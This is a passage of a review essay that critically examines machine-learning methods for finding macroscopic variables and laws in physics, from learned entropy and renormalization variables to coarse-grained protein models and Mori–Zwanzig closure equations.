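| Splitting and recombination | Dividing a system with a wall, or removing the wall, makes no difference | Insert a wall, then remove it | R² = 0.995 for each step |
| Stability | A vanishingly small addition cannot change the order | Embed a small piece of another image | Agreement approaches 100% as the piece shrinks |

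They also compared S̃ with a known formula. Discs that only repel one another should behave much like a two-dimensional van der Waals gas without attraction, whose entropy is

S = Nk ln[u(v − b)] + Ns₀.

Here N is the number of discs, u is the energy per disc, v is the area per disc, b = 2πR² accounts for the area from which discs of radius R exclude one another, and s₀ is a constant. In a slow compression, u rises by the same factor as v − b falls, so S stays constant. For each N, plotting S̃ against N ln[u(v − b)] gave a straight line, although any increasing function of the entropy would have put the states in the same order.

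But the lines for 500, 1,000, 1,500 and 2,000 discs had different slopes and intercepts, and Kuroyanagi and Yuge used the known formula to bring them into agreement. Every training pair came from a single process with a fixed number of discs, so nothing in the task linked the scales of S̃ for different numbers of discs. They tested whether S̃ is additive by combining a fraction of one state with the complementary fraction of another, and found R² = 0.977. However, the combined states had about as many discs as the originals, so this test does not show that S̃ grows correctly with system size.

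Kuroyanagi and Yuge conclude that the network learned the laws of thermodynamics from microscopic data without prior knowledge of them. This overstates what the network had to find. Transitivity is automatic, because S̃(X) ≤ S̃(Y) and S̃(Y) ≤ S̃(Z) imply S̃(X) ≤ S̃(Z) whatever S̃ is. Any two states are also comparable, because any two values of S̃ are. Lieb and Yngvason need a long argument to prove that one number orders all states, whereas here the design of the twin networks guaranteed it and the network had to learn which number.

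S̃ could have failed the other axioms. For example, it could have depended on the particular arrangement of the discs, but it hardly did. Kuroyanagi and Yuge suggest that S̃ did worse on scaling because masking part of an image doesn't remove exactly the right share of the discs.

People also built a good deal of physics into the experiment. They insulated the box, waited for the gas to settle before each snapshot, and asked about the order of events, a question that entropy naturally answers because of the second law. The gas was also an easy case, because the discs never covered more than 14% of the available area, far below the roughly 70% at which such discs start to order. *Foundations of entropy in complex systems* (2026) warns that when the parts of a system are correlated, the usual statistical entropy may have the Lieb–Yngvason properties only approximately, in the limit of large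 systems. Kuroyanagi and Yuge left attractive forces, phase transitions and quantum systems for later work.

The idea of learning from the direction of time is a few years older. In *Machine learning the thermodynamic arrow of time*, Seif, Hafezi and Jarzynski (2021) trained a classifier to tell whether a recorded trajectory was running forwards or backwards, and found that it relied on the entropy produced along the way. They studied very small systems, such as a single particle jostled by a fluid.

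Lier (2025), in *Machine Learning the H-theorem*, moved to a gas that starts far from equilibrium. In each of 500 simulations, 1,000 hard discs set off at the same speed in random directions, and collisions gradually produced the usual spread of speeds. Ludwig Boltzmann showed in 1872 that in such a gas the quantity

H = ∫ f(v) ln f(v) dv,

where f(v) is the distribution of velocities, should fall until equilibrium, provided that colliding particles have uncorrelated velocities. Lier trained a network on the list of velocities alone to give later states a higher number. After a separate choice of scale and offset for each run, the number followed H closely, although a version that penalized wrong orderings less sharply oscillated visibly at late times.

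This is weaker evidence than the straight lines for the piston, because every run relaxed from the same kind of initial state. Many quantities change steadily during that relaxation. For example, the average fourth power of the speed doubles between the start and equilibrium, and would order the states just as well. Lier proposes testing other starting conditions to see whether the network learned something general or only a measure of how far this one process has gone.

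### Choosing variables for renormalization

A single entropy describes a whole box. When a system has structure at many length scales, physicists often use renormalization. They replace the microscopic variables with fewer new ones, work out the rules these follow, and then repeat the process.

The simplest example is the one-dimensional Ising chain, a row of spins that each equal +1 or −1 and tend to align with their neighbours. The probability of an arrangement is proportional to exp(Ks₁s₂ + Ks₂s₃ + …), where K is the strength of the alignment divided by kT. To eliminate s₂, add up the contributions of its two possible values:

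exp[K(s₁ + s₃)] + exp[−K(s₁ + s₃)] = 2 cosh[K(s₁ + s₃)].

The result is 2 cosh 2K if s₁ and s₃ agree, and 2 if they differ. An expression of the form A exp(K′s₁s₃) takes the same two values if exp(2K′) = cosh 2K, which is equivalent to

tanh K′ = tanh² K.

Eliminating every other spin this way leaves another Ising chain with half as many spins and a weaker coupling. If K = 1, the new coupling is K′ ≈ 0.66, and further steps give 0.35, 0.11 and 0.013. Spins that are far enough apart are therefore almost independent, which is why such a chain is not a magnet at any temperature above zero.

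The calculation is simple because the surviving spins obey a rule of the same form as before. In two dimensions, eliminating every other spin produces couplings between more distant spins and among groups of four, and the list grows at each step, which is the closure problem again. A good choice of new variables keeps the list short. For the two-dimensional Ising model, Leo Kadanoff proposed in 1966 to replace each block of spins with one spin that follows the majority. In other systems the right variable may look nothing like the original parts. *Mutual Information, Neural Networks and the Renormalization Group* (Koch-Janusz and Ringel, 2017) stresses that somebody has to identify it before renormalization can begin.

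They proposed a criterion that a computer can apply. Let H be the few numbers that will replace a block, and let E be the environment, meaning everything beyond a buffer zone around the block. The best H is the one that maximizes the mutual information

I(H:E) = Σ P(h,e) ln[P(h,e)/(P(h)P(e))],

where the sum runs over all values h of H and e of E. It is zero if the block's summary says nothing about the environment, and it grows as one becomes a better guide to the other. The buffer excludes correlations that reach only a short distance. H can take only a few values, so it can't simply copy the block.

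Koch-Janusz and Ringel gave a neural network samples of the two-dimensional Ising model and let it replace each block of four spins with one number. The network weighted all four spins equally, which is Kadanoff's rule. Repeating the step on a grid of 128 by 128 spins located the critical temperature to within 1%. It also gave 1.0 ± 0.15 (the exact value is 1) for the exponent that describes how fast the correlation length grows near that temperature.

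The dimer model was a harder test. Dimers occupy links of a square grid so that every site belongs to exactly one dimer, like dominoes covering a board. Physicists knew from a mathematical mapping that the model's large-scale variables behave like electric fields, which record how the dimers are staggered. The network found these fields from samples alone. Koch-Janusz and Ringel also added pairs of tightly bound spins to the grid as a decoy. These pairs form a conspicuous pattern but have no effect at long distances, and the network gave them almost no weight. A similar network simply fitted to the samples produced quite different variables, so the criterion mattered more than the type of network.

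Mutual information is hard to estimate, which limited the method. Gökmen, Ringel and colleagues (2021), in *Statistical physics through the lens of real-space mutual information*, estimated it with a second network trained to recognize which summaries and environments belong together. They also used a wide buffer, which let them find the long-distance variables in one step instead of many.

They tested it on dimers that have lower energy when they lie side by side. At low temperature these settle into one of four ordered arrangements, and the summary retained ln 4 of information, just enough to identify which one. One of the learned variables was identical to a known order parameter, a quantity whose value indicates which phase a system is in. Another had a scaling dimension of 1.00037, against a theoretical value of 1. The scaling dimension determines how quickly a variable's correlations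 fade with distance. The method also returned an apparent order parameter that is nonzero only because the simulated sample is finite. A user without the existing theory could have taken it as evidence of a separate phase.

These examples all recovered known variables. *Compression theory for inhomogeneous systems* by Gökmen, Biswas and colleagues (2023) applied the same approach to an open problem, the collective behaviour of dimers on a quasicrystal. This quasicrystal is a pattern of squares and rhombi that has long-range order but never repeats, and enlarging it by certain fixed factors reproduces it. Physicists had conjectured that the dimers' collective behaviour also looks the same after such enlargements, but nobody had proved this or found a mechanism.

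Gökmen and colleagues had the program compress each block of the pattern into a string of bits, adding bits until the mutual information stopped rising. Around the sites where eight links of the enlarged pattern meet, the program used four bits. Four bits allow 16 codes, but only eight appeared, all equally often. These eight form a ring in which neighbouring codes differ by one bit, and turning the block by 45 degrees moves the code one place along the ring. The new variable is like a clock hand with eight positions, one for each link.

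The hand at each site pointed along a link to exactly one neighbour, whose hand pointed back. The hands therefore formed larger dimers that obeyed the same rule as the small ones. The pattern reappeared at the next scale up, where a single variable summarized 2,760 links. This supports the conjecture at three successive scales but doesn't prove it.

This is one of the best results in the field because the variables were new and helped with an open question. People still contributed the conjecture, chose blocks that followed the quasicrystal's structure and worked out what the bit strings meant. Gökmen and colleagues consider the program's part effectively impossible by intuition alone, since a large block has around 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible arrangements of dimers.

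Later work has extended the approach to other systems. *Application of deep neural networks for computing the renormalization group flow* (2025) applies an equivalent criterion, minimizing the mutual information among the discarded variables, to a standard two-dimensional field theory. *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* (2026) describes a version for systems that change over time, in which the distant past or future takes the place of the distant environment.

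### Variables that predict each other

Zhang and Walker drop the requirement that the two things being compared lie far apart in space. Their program, MacroNet, takes pairs of observations (u, v) of any kind, such as a system's state now and later, or the settings of an experiment and the pattern that results. Two values of u belong to the same macrostate if they give the same predictions about the macrostate of v, and the same holds in reverse. Because each grouping depends on the other, the program has to learn them together. One network turns u into a few numbers φ(u), another turns v into the same number of values ψ(v), and training reduces the average of

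|φ(u) − ψ(v)|².

If both networks always returned zero, the prediction would be perfect but useless. Zhang and Walker prevent this by adding a term that pushes the outputs towards independent normal distributions, which forces them to vary.

They tried the method on a mass on a spring, where u was the position and momentum at one moment and v was the position and momentum after a random delay of up to one full period. The learned number was a function of the energy, because the random delay makes the later point in the swing completely unpredictable, so the two observations have only energy in common. An older definition by Cosma Shalizi and Cristopher Moore, which groups states that have the same future, would miss the energy because two states with equal energy at different points in the swing have different futures.

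The more ambitious example was a model of two reacting chemicals that form spots and stripes. Four constants control how the chemicals react and spread. MacroNet learned macrostates shared by the constants and the patterns. Its networks also run backwards, so Zhang and Walker could give it a pattern and get sets of constants that produced similar patterns. Two reaction constants affected the type of pattern more than one chemical's diffusion rate did.

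This is useful for design, but it falls short of a law. The learned variables have no formula or name, and the researchers judged by eye that the patterns were alike. People also chose which observations to pair and how many variables to keep, and in the spring example the choice of pairs almost determined the answer.

*Atom as an Agent* (2026) applies a related idea to magnets. Each site proposes a value for a shared variable that would help predict its own spin, and neighbouring sites accept or reject the proposal according to their own predictions. The shared variable eventually acts as an order parameter. The paper leaves open how usefulness for prediction relates in general to thermodynamic order.

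### Have learned order parameters been new?

Most research on learned macroscopic variables has focused on phase transitions, because a good order parameter is easy to recognize once found. In 2016 Lei Wang applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which data vary most, to samples of the Ising model. The leading component tracked the magnetization, the textbook order parameter.

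Neural networks can sometimes find a transition without an order parameter. Özönder (2025), in *Attention to Order*, trained a transformer, the type of network behind language models, on Ising samples at different temperatures. The network learned ordered samples more easily than disordered ones, and this difference alone revealed the transition. *Machine learning in phase transition analysis of lattice quantum gravity* (2025) compared 14 methods on three transitions in a model of quantum spacetime. Most of the seven that learned from labelled examples located the transitions well. For one transition, only one input feature gave correct results, and it matched the order parameter physicists already used.

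Other methods are designed to produce formulas. The history of a magnet called the kagome antiferromagnet shows why such methods are useful. Physicists found one hidden pattern in how its spins align, later realized there was a second, and later still worked out the best order parameter for it. *Probing hidden spin order with interpretable machine learning* (2018) introduced a method that extracts such order parameters as explicit formulas from samples of spins that look featureless. *Identification of hidden order and emergent constraints in frustrated magnets* (2019) extended the method to magnets whose spins obey a local rule without settling into any order.

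Some studies have reported phases that nobody had observed before. *Machine learning discovery of new phases in programmable quantum simulator snapshots* (2021) analysed images of an array of atoms with adjustable interactions. It found a "rhombic" phase that earlier analysis had missed, and a transition in which only the edge of the array becomes ordered. Theorists had already predicted the rhombic phase, so the method confirmed an existing idea in that case.

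Two systems from 2026 automate more of the search. In the first, *Autonomous phase discovery* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a neural network compresses each ground state (the state of lowest energy) of a quantum model into a few numbers. A program then adjusts the model's interactions to move these numbers as far as possible from those of the phases it has already visited. On a chain of spins with up to 200 phases, it found up to 25 more phases than random sampling did with the same number of calculations. People still have to work out how the phases differ.

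*Fully Automated Discovery of Phase Diagrams Using Agentic Large Language Models* (Amelung, Nägele and Marquardt, 2026) addresses that gap with Phasonaut, a pair of language-model agents. One agent examines simulated spins, writes code for candidate order parameters and explains them in words. The other chooses further measurements and draws the boundaries between phases. The agents receive the type of spins and lattice, but not the forces. They recovered known phase diagrams of classical and quantum models with good accuracy, although results for some models varied considerably between runs.

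Amelung and colleagues regard the language model's knowledge of physics as an advantage, and it is one for mapping an unfamiliar material. But it makes the recovery of order parameters harder to interpret, because magnetization, chirality and the other usual ones are in the textbooks that such models learn from. The researchers also gave the agents detailed lists of steps to follow and general information about types of phases.

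The clearest example of a new variable that obeys a law is "softness", which predates all of these systems and isn't an order parameter in the usual sense. When a liquid cools into a glass, its particles slow down enormously, but their arrangement hardly seems to change. In *A structural approach to relaxation in glassy liquids*, Schoenholz, Cubuk and colleagues (2015) tested whether the arrangement could still predict which particles will move next. They described the surroundings of each particle in a simulated liquid with 166 numbers, based on distances and angles to its neighbours. They then trained a support vector machine, which separates two groups of points with a flat boundary, to distinguish particles about to change places from particles that had stayed put for a long time. A particle's softness, S, is its distance from this boundary, positive on the mobile side.

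In data not used for training, 90% of the particles about to move had positive softness. More important, softness obeyed a simple law. At temperature T, the probability that a particle of softness S moves is

P = exp(Σ − ΔE/T),

where both the energy barrier ΔE = e₀ − e₁S and the term Σ = Σ₀ − Σ₁S depend almost linearly on softness. Collecting the terms in ln P that contain S gives S(e₁/T − Σ₁), which vanishes at T₀ = e₁/Σ₁. Above this temperature the local arrangement should no longer matter in the way it does in a glassy liquid. The predicted T₀ agreed well with the temperature at which other researchers had seen glassy behaviour begin, at all four densities tested.

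People found the law by plotting the probabilities and recognizing the form. They also supplied the 166 measurements and decided what counted as a move. Two of those measurements, which describe how many neighbours sit at the most common distances, predicted moves with 77% accuracy alone, which fits the old idea that crowded neighbours cage a particle. Still, the variable was new, and it led to a prediction that independent data supported.

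The law isn't closed, because a particle's softness changes when its neighbours move. When Schoenholz and colleagues ignored this, their forecast of how the liquid relaxes became less accurate at long times. Including the changes measured in the simulation made the agreement excellent, but they had no equation for those changes. In *Building a "trap model" of glassy dynamics from a local structural predictor*, Ridout (2023) later tried a simple model of how softness evolves, which reproduced many of its qualitative features but not others.

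## Coarse-grained molecular models

Softness was a new variable whose law remained incomplete. Chemists who simulate proteins usually choose the variables by hand instead, and use machine learning to find out how they interact. A protein is a chain of amino acids, called residues once linked, and even a small one in water involves thousands of atoms. Atomistic molecular dynamics advances by a few femtoseconds per step, so simulating a protein that folds in a microsecond takes hundreds of millions of steps.

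A coarse-grained molecular model replaces groups of atoms with single particles called beads, and usually leaves out the water. It runs faster because it has far fewer particles and each step can cover more time (Durumeric, Chen and colleagues, 2024, *Learning data-efficient coarse-grained molecular dynamics from forces and noise*). Many learned models keep certain atoms as beads and discard the rest. A common choice is one bead per residue, placed at the backbone carbon that carries the side chain. The remaining task is to find an energy U(R) for the bead positions R that makes the beads behave as if the other atoms were still there.

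### The effective energy of the beads

Many atomic arrangements r correspond to each bead arrangement R. At temperature T, each r occurs with a probability proportional to exp[−u(r)/kT], where u is the atomistic energy. The beads have the right probabilities if exp[−U(R)/kT] equals the sum of these weights, so

U(R) = −kT ln Σ exp[−u(r)/kT],

where the sum runs over every r that maps to R (for continuous positions, it is an integral). U is therefore a free energy. It is low if the hidden atoms have low energy, but also if they have many possible arrangements.

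Eliminating every other spin from the Ising chain was the same kind of sum, and in two dimensions the elimination produced couplings among groups of spins. Similarly, according to *A strategic roadmap for an atomistic machine-learning ecosystem* (2026), the exact U for molecules generally couples many beads at once, even if the atomistic energy consists mostly of terms that each involve a few atoms. Formulas for pairs of beads miss part of U, which is the main reason for using neural networks.

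A small example shows what it means for U to be a free energy. Suppose two beads can be near each other or far apart. The near state has energy −2 and one hidden arrangement, and the far state has energy 0 and ten hidden arrangements. Then

U(near) = −2,

U(far) = −kT ln 10 = −2.30 kT,

U(far) − U(near) = 2 − 2.30 kT.

At kT = 0.5 the difference is 0.85, and the near state is 5.5 times as likely as the far one. At kT = 1 it is −0.30, and the far state is 1.35 times as likely as the near one.

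Suppose a network learns U perfectly at kT = 0.5 and someone then runs it at kT = 1. The network still gives a difference of 0.85, so it predicts that the near state is 2.3 times as likely as the far one, when the near state should be less likely. The 0.85 is the sum of an energy difference of 2 and an entropy term of −1.15, and only the entropy term should have doubled with the temperature.

Venturin and Clementi (2026), in *Temperature transferable Machine Learned Coarse Grained model for proteins*, measured this effect in chignolin, a protein of 10 residues. They simulated all its atoms at five temperatures, trained one bead model at 320 K and another at 380 K, and ran both models at all five temperatures. The table gives the free energy of the unfolded state minus that of the folded state, in kcal/mol, so a positive value means the folded state is more stable.

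| Model | 300 K | 320 K | 350 K | 380 K | 400 K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All atoms | 1.80 | 1.59 | 1.49 | 1.41 | 1.02 |
| Beads, trained at 320 K | 2.55 | 2.49 | 0.70 | −0.63 | −1.52 |
| Beads, trained at 380 K | 3.04 | 2.78 | 2.10 | 0.87 | 0.07 |
| Beads, trained at both, with temperature as an input | 2.34 | 2.13 | 1.56 | 0.79 | 0.27 |

Many of the differences mean little because the uncertainties in the first row range from 0.24 to 0.77. But the 320 K model clearly fails at 400 K, where chignolin is folded about 13% of the time, compared with 78% in the atomistic simulation.

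This error is the opposite of the one in the example, where the fixed energy made the compact state too stable on heating. The simulation already counts the many shapes an unfolded chain of beads can take. The hidden atoms apparently stabilize the folded state, plausibly because they include water, which becomes less ordered when a protein folds and buries its oily parts. This entropy gain matters more as the temperature rises.

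The remedy uses the thermodynamic relation U = E − TS, where E(R) is the average atomistic energy and S(R) = −∂U/∂T is the entropy of the hidden atoms. In the example, E is higher by 2 and S by 2.30k in the far state. Venturin and Clementi made temperature an input to their network and differentiated its output to get E and S, so the two are always consistent. The model stayed within 0.75 kcal/mol of the atomistic values at all five temperatures, including three that were not in its training data. To get the heat capacity right as well, they had to add average energies from atomistic simulations at more temperatures.

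### Force matching

Nobody can evaluate the sum for a real protein, but simulations can sample its slope. Differentiating U with respect to a bead's position gives

−∂U/∂R = Σ f(r) exp[−u(r)/kT] / Σ exp[−u(r)/kT],

where f = −∂u/∂R is the force on the atom that became the bead. The exact force on a bead is therefore the atomic force averaged over all the hidden arrangements. I­n force matching, a network that predicts a force F(R) learns from individual snapshots by minimizing the average of |f(r) − F(R)|². If f̄(R) is the exact average force, this quantity splits into two parts:

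⟨|f − F|²⟩ = ⟨|f − f̄|²⟩ + ⟨|f̄ − F|²⟩.

The first part comes from the motion of the hidden atoms, and training cannot change it. The second part is zero when F = f̄. With enough data and a flexible enough network, force matching therefore recovers f̄, even though the force in almost every single snapshot differs from f̄.

The jostling creates two practical problems. One is judging when a model is good. In *An Exploration of Physical and Chemical Representation in Coarse-Grained, Machine-Learned Protein Models*, Pasos-Trejo, Sagresti and Clementi (2026) note that the training error does not measure a model's quality, so they chose which stage of training to use by inspecting the resulting simulations. This is reasonable, but it lets researchers pick a version that resembles an answer they already have.

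The other problem is the amount of data required. Park, Chennakesavalu and Rotskoff (2026), in *Scaling Transferable Coarse-graining with Mean Force Matching*, averaged the forces before training. They held the bead atoms fixed, simulated the rest for 2 to 4 nanoseconds and recorded the mean force. A network trained on 2,000 of these averages predicted forces in unfamiliar proteins better than one trained on 750,000 snapshots. The full set of 20,000 averages also took 87% less simulation time to produce than a comparison set of a million snapshots.

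### Proteins outside the training data

A bead model trained on one protein may be useful for studying that protein, but it gives little evidence of whether the network has found general rules. *Machine learning coarse-grained potentials of protein thermodynamics* (Majewski, Pérez and colleagues, 2023) fitted twelve proteins with a single network, but all twelve were in its training data. *Navigating protein landscapes with a machine-learned transferable coarse-grained model* (Charron, Bonneau and colleagues, 2025) tested a network on proteins that were not in its training data.

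The training data came from atomistic simulations of 50 small protein domains in their folded states and 1,245 pairs of one- or two-residue fragments. These simulations used a conventional force field rather than forces from DFT, so the model also has that force field's errors. It represents each residue with five beads (four for glycine, the smallest). A fixed energy term keeps bond lengths and angles realistic and stops beads from overlapping. The network supplies the rest of the energy, and without it the chains never folded.

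No test protein had a sequence more than 40% similar to any in the training data. For chignolin, TRPcage (20 residues) and villin (35 residues), the correct folded state had the lowest free energy. The model also produced a misfolded form of chignolin that appears in atomistic simulations. Two larger proteins, with 54 and 73 residues, folded correctly from fully stretched chains. Atomistic simulations of these two would take too long to show folding, so Charron and colleagues could compare only the folded states.

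Structure prediction programs such as AlphaFold predict folded shapes more accurately than the bead model, but the bead model also predicts unfolded and partly folded states and their relative stability. The disordered fragment PUMA folds into a helix when it binds to the protein MCL-1, a situation absent from the model's training data. In the simulations, PUMA formed a stable helix beside MCL-1, but not alone or beside ubiquitin, a protein not known to make it fold. For mutations of ubiquitin, predicted changes in stability had a correlation of 0.63 with experiment and an average error of 1.25 kcal/mol.

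Charron and colleagues report that the model runs several orders of magnitude faster than atomistic simulation. *FlashSchNet* (2026) later made it 6.5 times faster, matching the speed of Martini, a popular bead model built from hand-chosen formulas.

The model failed most clearly on BBA, a 28-residue protein with a helix and a hairpin. It found the folded state but made it less stable than the unfolded one. It also made intrinsically disordered proteins, which have no fixed shape, too compact and too structured. The results were sensitive to the hand-built energy term, and all the training data came from a single temperature.

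Park and colleagues did better on BBA. Their best models, trained on 100,000 mean forces, reproduced its folded state even though the training data did not include BBA, whereas a network of the same design trained on snapshots formed the helix but not the hairpin. However, these larger networks are still not dramatically faster than atomistic simulation.

The most ambitious successor so far is AMARO v2.0, which Mirarchi, Farr and colleagues (2026) introduced in *A unified coarse-grained neural network potential for the dynamics of biomolecular complexes*. It covers both proteins and drug-like molecules, and can simulate one binding to the other. To keep enough chemical detail for this, it removes only the water, dissolved ions and hydrogen atoms, and labels each remaining atom with the number of hydrogens that were bonded to it.

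Mirarchi and colleagues simulated the small molecule benzamidine binding to the enzyme trypsin, placing it at 100 different starting positions away from the enzyme. Each run used four hours of computing on a graphics processor. Benzamidine reached its known binding position in 30 runs with the coarse-grained model and in 9 with an atomistic model. They restrained most of the enzyme's backbone and stopped the molecule from drifting away.

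The method also worked in 14 of 50 runs with a drug-like molecule and the protein TYK2. But with CDK8, the molecule did not reach the right site in any of 25 runs and mostly stuck to other parts of the surface. With SHP2, it reached the right region but in the wrong orientation. In simulations of HIF2A, the two chains of the complex rotated by about 54 degrees relative to each other. AMARO v2.0 also overestimates binding strength. For trypsin and benzamidine, it gave a binding free energy of −11.6 kcal/mol, compared with −6.2 from experiment and −5.8 from the atomistic model.

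### Why the rates can still be wrong

Even a perfect U determines only the fraction of time the beads spend in each arrangement, not how fast they switch between arrangements. In the two-state example at kT = 0.5, the beads spend 5.5 times as long together as apart at equilibrium. That ratio is the same whether they stay together for 5.5 microseconds and apart for 1 microsecond, or together for 5.5 seconds and apart for 1 second.

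The missing information is in the drag and random kicks from the atoms that were removed. A simple equation for a bead's motion is

γ dR/dt = −∂U/∂R + random force,

where γ is the drag coefficient and the strength of the random force is matched to γ and the temperature. The probabilities settle at exp(−U/kT) whatever the value of γ, but doubling γ makes every process take twice as long. Force matching does not determine γ. If the hidden atoms respond slowly, no constant γ is enough, because the force on a bead then also depends on its past, and the equation needs memory terms.

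Rates also depend on the barriers between states, where force matching is weak. Molecules spend little time at the top of a barrier, so few training examples come from there. Errors in this region hardly affect the populations of the states on either side, but at 300 K, an error of 1 kcal/mol in a barrier's height changes the rate about fivefold. Venturin and Clementi found that none of their models reproduced the region between folded and unfolded chignolin well, and Park and colleagues report the same weakness.

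AMARO v2.0 shows that a wrong rate can even be an advantage. It simulates 164 nanoseconds a day, compared with 592 for the atomistic model, but it found the binding position more often because benzamidine bound much sooner in simulated time. Mirarchi and colleagues estimated its binding rate at about 90 times the experimental rate and the atomistic model's at about 14 times, though the uncertainty in each estimate was larger than the estimate itself. AMARO's equilibrium was also wrong, so drag cannot be the only cause of the error in its rate.

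### Who chooses the beads

These models are effective theories that a computer can simulate. They have fewer variables than the atomistic theory and work only for a limited range of temperatures and types of molecule. Charron and colleagues' tests show that at least some of what the models learn carries over to new proteins. In most cases, though, people decided what the beads would be.

Pasos-Trejo and colleagues examined how much this decision matters by training separate models of four small proteins with seven choices of beads. More detail often didn't help. For every protein except chignolin, at least one model with a single bead per residue matched the atomistic simulation better than both models with five beads per residue, and it took less compute to run. They suggest that a network with fewer beads has fewer possible interactions to learn, but caution that the result may not hold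 for a model meant to cover many proteins.

They also gave every bead in chignolin the same label, which removed all information about the protein's sequence. Simulations with a large enough network still visited all the protein's main states. The network must have learned the behaviour of that one molecule, since it couldn't learn how sequence determines shape without sequence information. The same test on BBA produced no stable states. Good results on a small protein in the training data are therefore weak evidence that a network has learned a general theory.

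Some proposed methods learn the beads together with their energy, but these are harder to combine with the most efficient training. Park and colleagues' mean forces apply to only one choice of beads, so changing the beads means rerunning all the atomistic simulations.

The networks also don't provide a written law. U is a function stored in a network's weights, and finding out what it implies for a new protein requires running the simulation. *MOFF2* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) keeps more of the theory readable by using explicit energy terms, one for each pair of residue types and another that depends on how crowded the surroundings are. The fitted values show patterns that make chemical sense, and the model works for both folded and disordered proteins. However, the researchers chose the general form of the energy.

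## Learning closed equations for averaged quantities

The bead models of proteins gave wrong rates partly because the atoms they left out still act on the beads, with forces that can depend on the recent past. The same problem arises whenever someone averages over molecules and looks for an equation that contains only the averages.

### A stress that depends on unseen shapes

A liquid with long polymer molecules dissolved in it flows according to

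ρ(∂u/∂t + u·∇u) = −∇p + η∇²u + ∇·τ + g,

where u is the velocity, ρ the density, p the pressure, η the viscosity of the solvent and g any outside force. Without τ, this is the Navier–Stokes equation. The stress τ comes from the polymers, which resist stretching and pull on the liquid around them. It depends on the shapes of the molecules, which the velocity does not record. Ge and Lei (2026), in *Variational learning of energy-stable macroscopic flow equations from microscopic laws*, set out to learn the missing equations for τ.

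The simplest model of a polymer is a dumbbell, two beads joined by a spring. Suppose the flow stretches it along one direction at a rate ε. Let r be its length, H the stiffness of the spring and ζ the drag on each bead. If the spring pulls with force Hr, then n dumbbells per unit volume produce a stress of nH⟨r²⟩ − nkT, where the angle brackets mean an average over molecules, and

d⟨r²⟩/dt = 2ε⟨r²⟩ − (4H/ζ)⟨r²⟩ + 4kT/ζ.

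The terms on the right describe stretching by the flow, the pull of the spring and random kicks from the solvent. Since ⟨r²⟩ is the only average that appears, adding it as a variable closes the equations.

A real molecule has a maximum length L, and a common formula for its force is Hr/(1 − r²/L²). The stress and the spring term then contain the average of r²/(1 − r²/L²), which ⟨r²⟩ does not determine. If every molecule has r² = 0.5L², this average is L². If half of them have r² = 0.1L² and the other half 0.9L², ⟨r²⟩ is the same but the average is 4.6L², because the nearly straight molecules pull much harder. An equation for this average would contain yet another unknown average. A widely used closure called FENE-P replaces r² in the denominator with its mean, so it gives L² in both cases.

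### The exact equation and its memory

In the early 1960s, Robert Zwanzig and Hajime Mori worked out what remains when one eliminates the hidden variables exactly. For a set of chosen variables X, the result has the form

dX/dt = f̄(X) + ∫₀ᵗ K(X(t−s), s) ds + ξ(t),

as in *Ergodic properties of quasi-Markovian generalized Langevin equations with configuration dependent noise* (2018). The instantaneous term f̄(X) is the average rate of change for the present value of X. The memory integral is there because X influenced the hidden variables in the past, and they now act back on it. The last term, ξ, depends on where the hidden variables started. Nobody who tracks only X knows that, so ξ looks like noise.

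All three terms appear in an example with one chosen variable x and one hidden variable y:

dx/dt = −x − y, dy/dt = λ(x − y).

Here y follows x with a delay of about 1/λ. Solving the second equation for y and substituting the solution into the first gives

dx/dt = −x − λ∫₀ᵗ exp(−λs) x(t−s) ds − exp(−λt) y(0).

If λ = 100, the integral reaches back only about 0.01 time units. x barely changes in that time, so we can replace x(t−s) with x(t). The area under the kernel λexp(−λs) is 1, so the equation becomes dx/dt = −2x, which has no memory. The exact decay rate is 2.02, so the error is 1%.

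If λ = 1, the hidden variable is as slow as the chosen one, and the memoryless equation fails. When x starts at 1 and y at 0, the exact solution for x is exp(−t) cos t, which first crosses zero at t = 1.57. If y starts at 1 instead, x first crosses zero at t = 0.79. The memoryless equation predicts exp(−2t) in both cases, which never reaches zero.

This is why scale separation matters for closure. *Generalized Langevin equations for systems with local interactions* (2019) points out that the hidden motion generally has about the same time scale as the quantity of interest, which makes the memory and the noise hard to approximate. The Mori–Zwanzig equation is still exact in these cases, but K and ξ depend on all the hidden motion. According to the lecture notes *Projection Operator The Mori-Zwanzig method of projection operators* (2025), physicists who derive the standard equation for Brownian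 motion this way postulate that the memory is instantaneous. The drag coefficient is then the area under the memory kernel, so the energy of the beads alone could not supply it.

Another way to remove the memory is to add variables. In the example, tracking both x and y gives two equations with no memory. *The Mori-Zwanzig formalism for the derivation of a fluctuating heat conduction model* (2017) does this systematically, by approximating the kernel with exponentials and representing them with additional variables. Most of the learned closures below also add variables, but use a network to find them.

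### Short bursts of simulation

Before researchers used modern neural networks to learn such equations, Kevrekidis and Gear showed in *Equation-Free Multiscale Computation* how to predict averaged quantities without them. To predict a density, their program creates particles that match the current density, simulates them briefly and measures how fast the density changes. It uses this rate to jump ahead, then repeats the process. The new particles start with the wrong details, so the hidden quantities must settle before the density changes much. This method, which they call "closure on demand", produces numbers rather than a law, and every new prediction requires more microscopic simulation.

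Lee, Kooshkbaghi and colleagues (2019), in *Coarse-scale PDEs from fine-scale observations via machine learning*, kept the result of the simulations as an equation. They simulated two reacting chemicals with a lattice Boltzmann model, which tracks how much of each chemical moves left, moves right or stays put at each point. The known macroscopic law for the first chemical's concentration a is

∂a/∂t = ∂²a/∂x² + a − a³ − b,

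where b is the concentration of the second, which has a similar equation. Lee and colleagues trained a neural network and a statistical method called Gaussian process regression to predict the rates of change from the concentrations and their first two spatial derivatives. In a long run from a new starting state, the learned equations differed from the known ones by about 1.6% of each concentration's range on average. A procedure for ranking the inputs also picked out exactly those in the known equations.

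According to a second procedure, the first derivative of a could replace the second. The resulting equations differed from the known ones by only 2.0–2.4%, but they cannot be right in general, because diffusion flattens a sharp peak faster than a broad one, and the first derivative is zero at the top of both. The wrong input worked because all the training runs, and the test run, started near the same repeating pattern. Kevrekidis, a co-author, asked in AIP's *Using machine learning to extract coarse-scale PDEs from fine-scale data* (2020) how one can tell that two different-looking formulas are the same law. The two formulas here agree near the training data but would give different results from starting states far from it.

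Arbabi and Kevrekidis (2020), in *Particles to Partial Differential Equations Parsimoniously*, started from individual particles. At each step a particle moves forward in proportion to the local density and receives a random kick. Its average drift speed is ρ/2, where ρ is now the density of particles, so the flux is ρ²/2 − ν ∂ρ/∂x and the density follows Burgers' equation,

∂ρ/∂t = −ρ ∂ρ/∂x + ν ∂²ρ/∂x².

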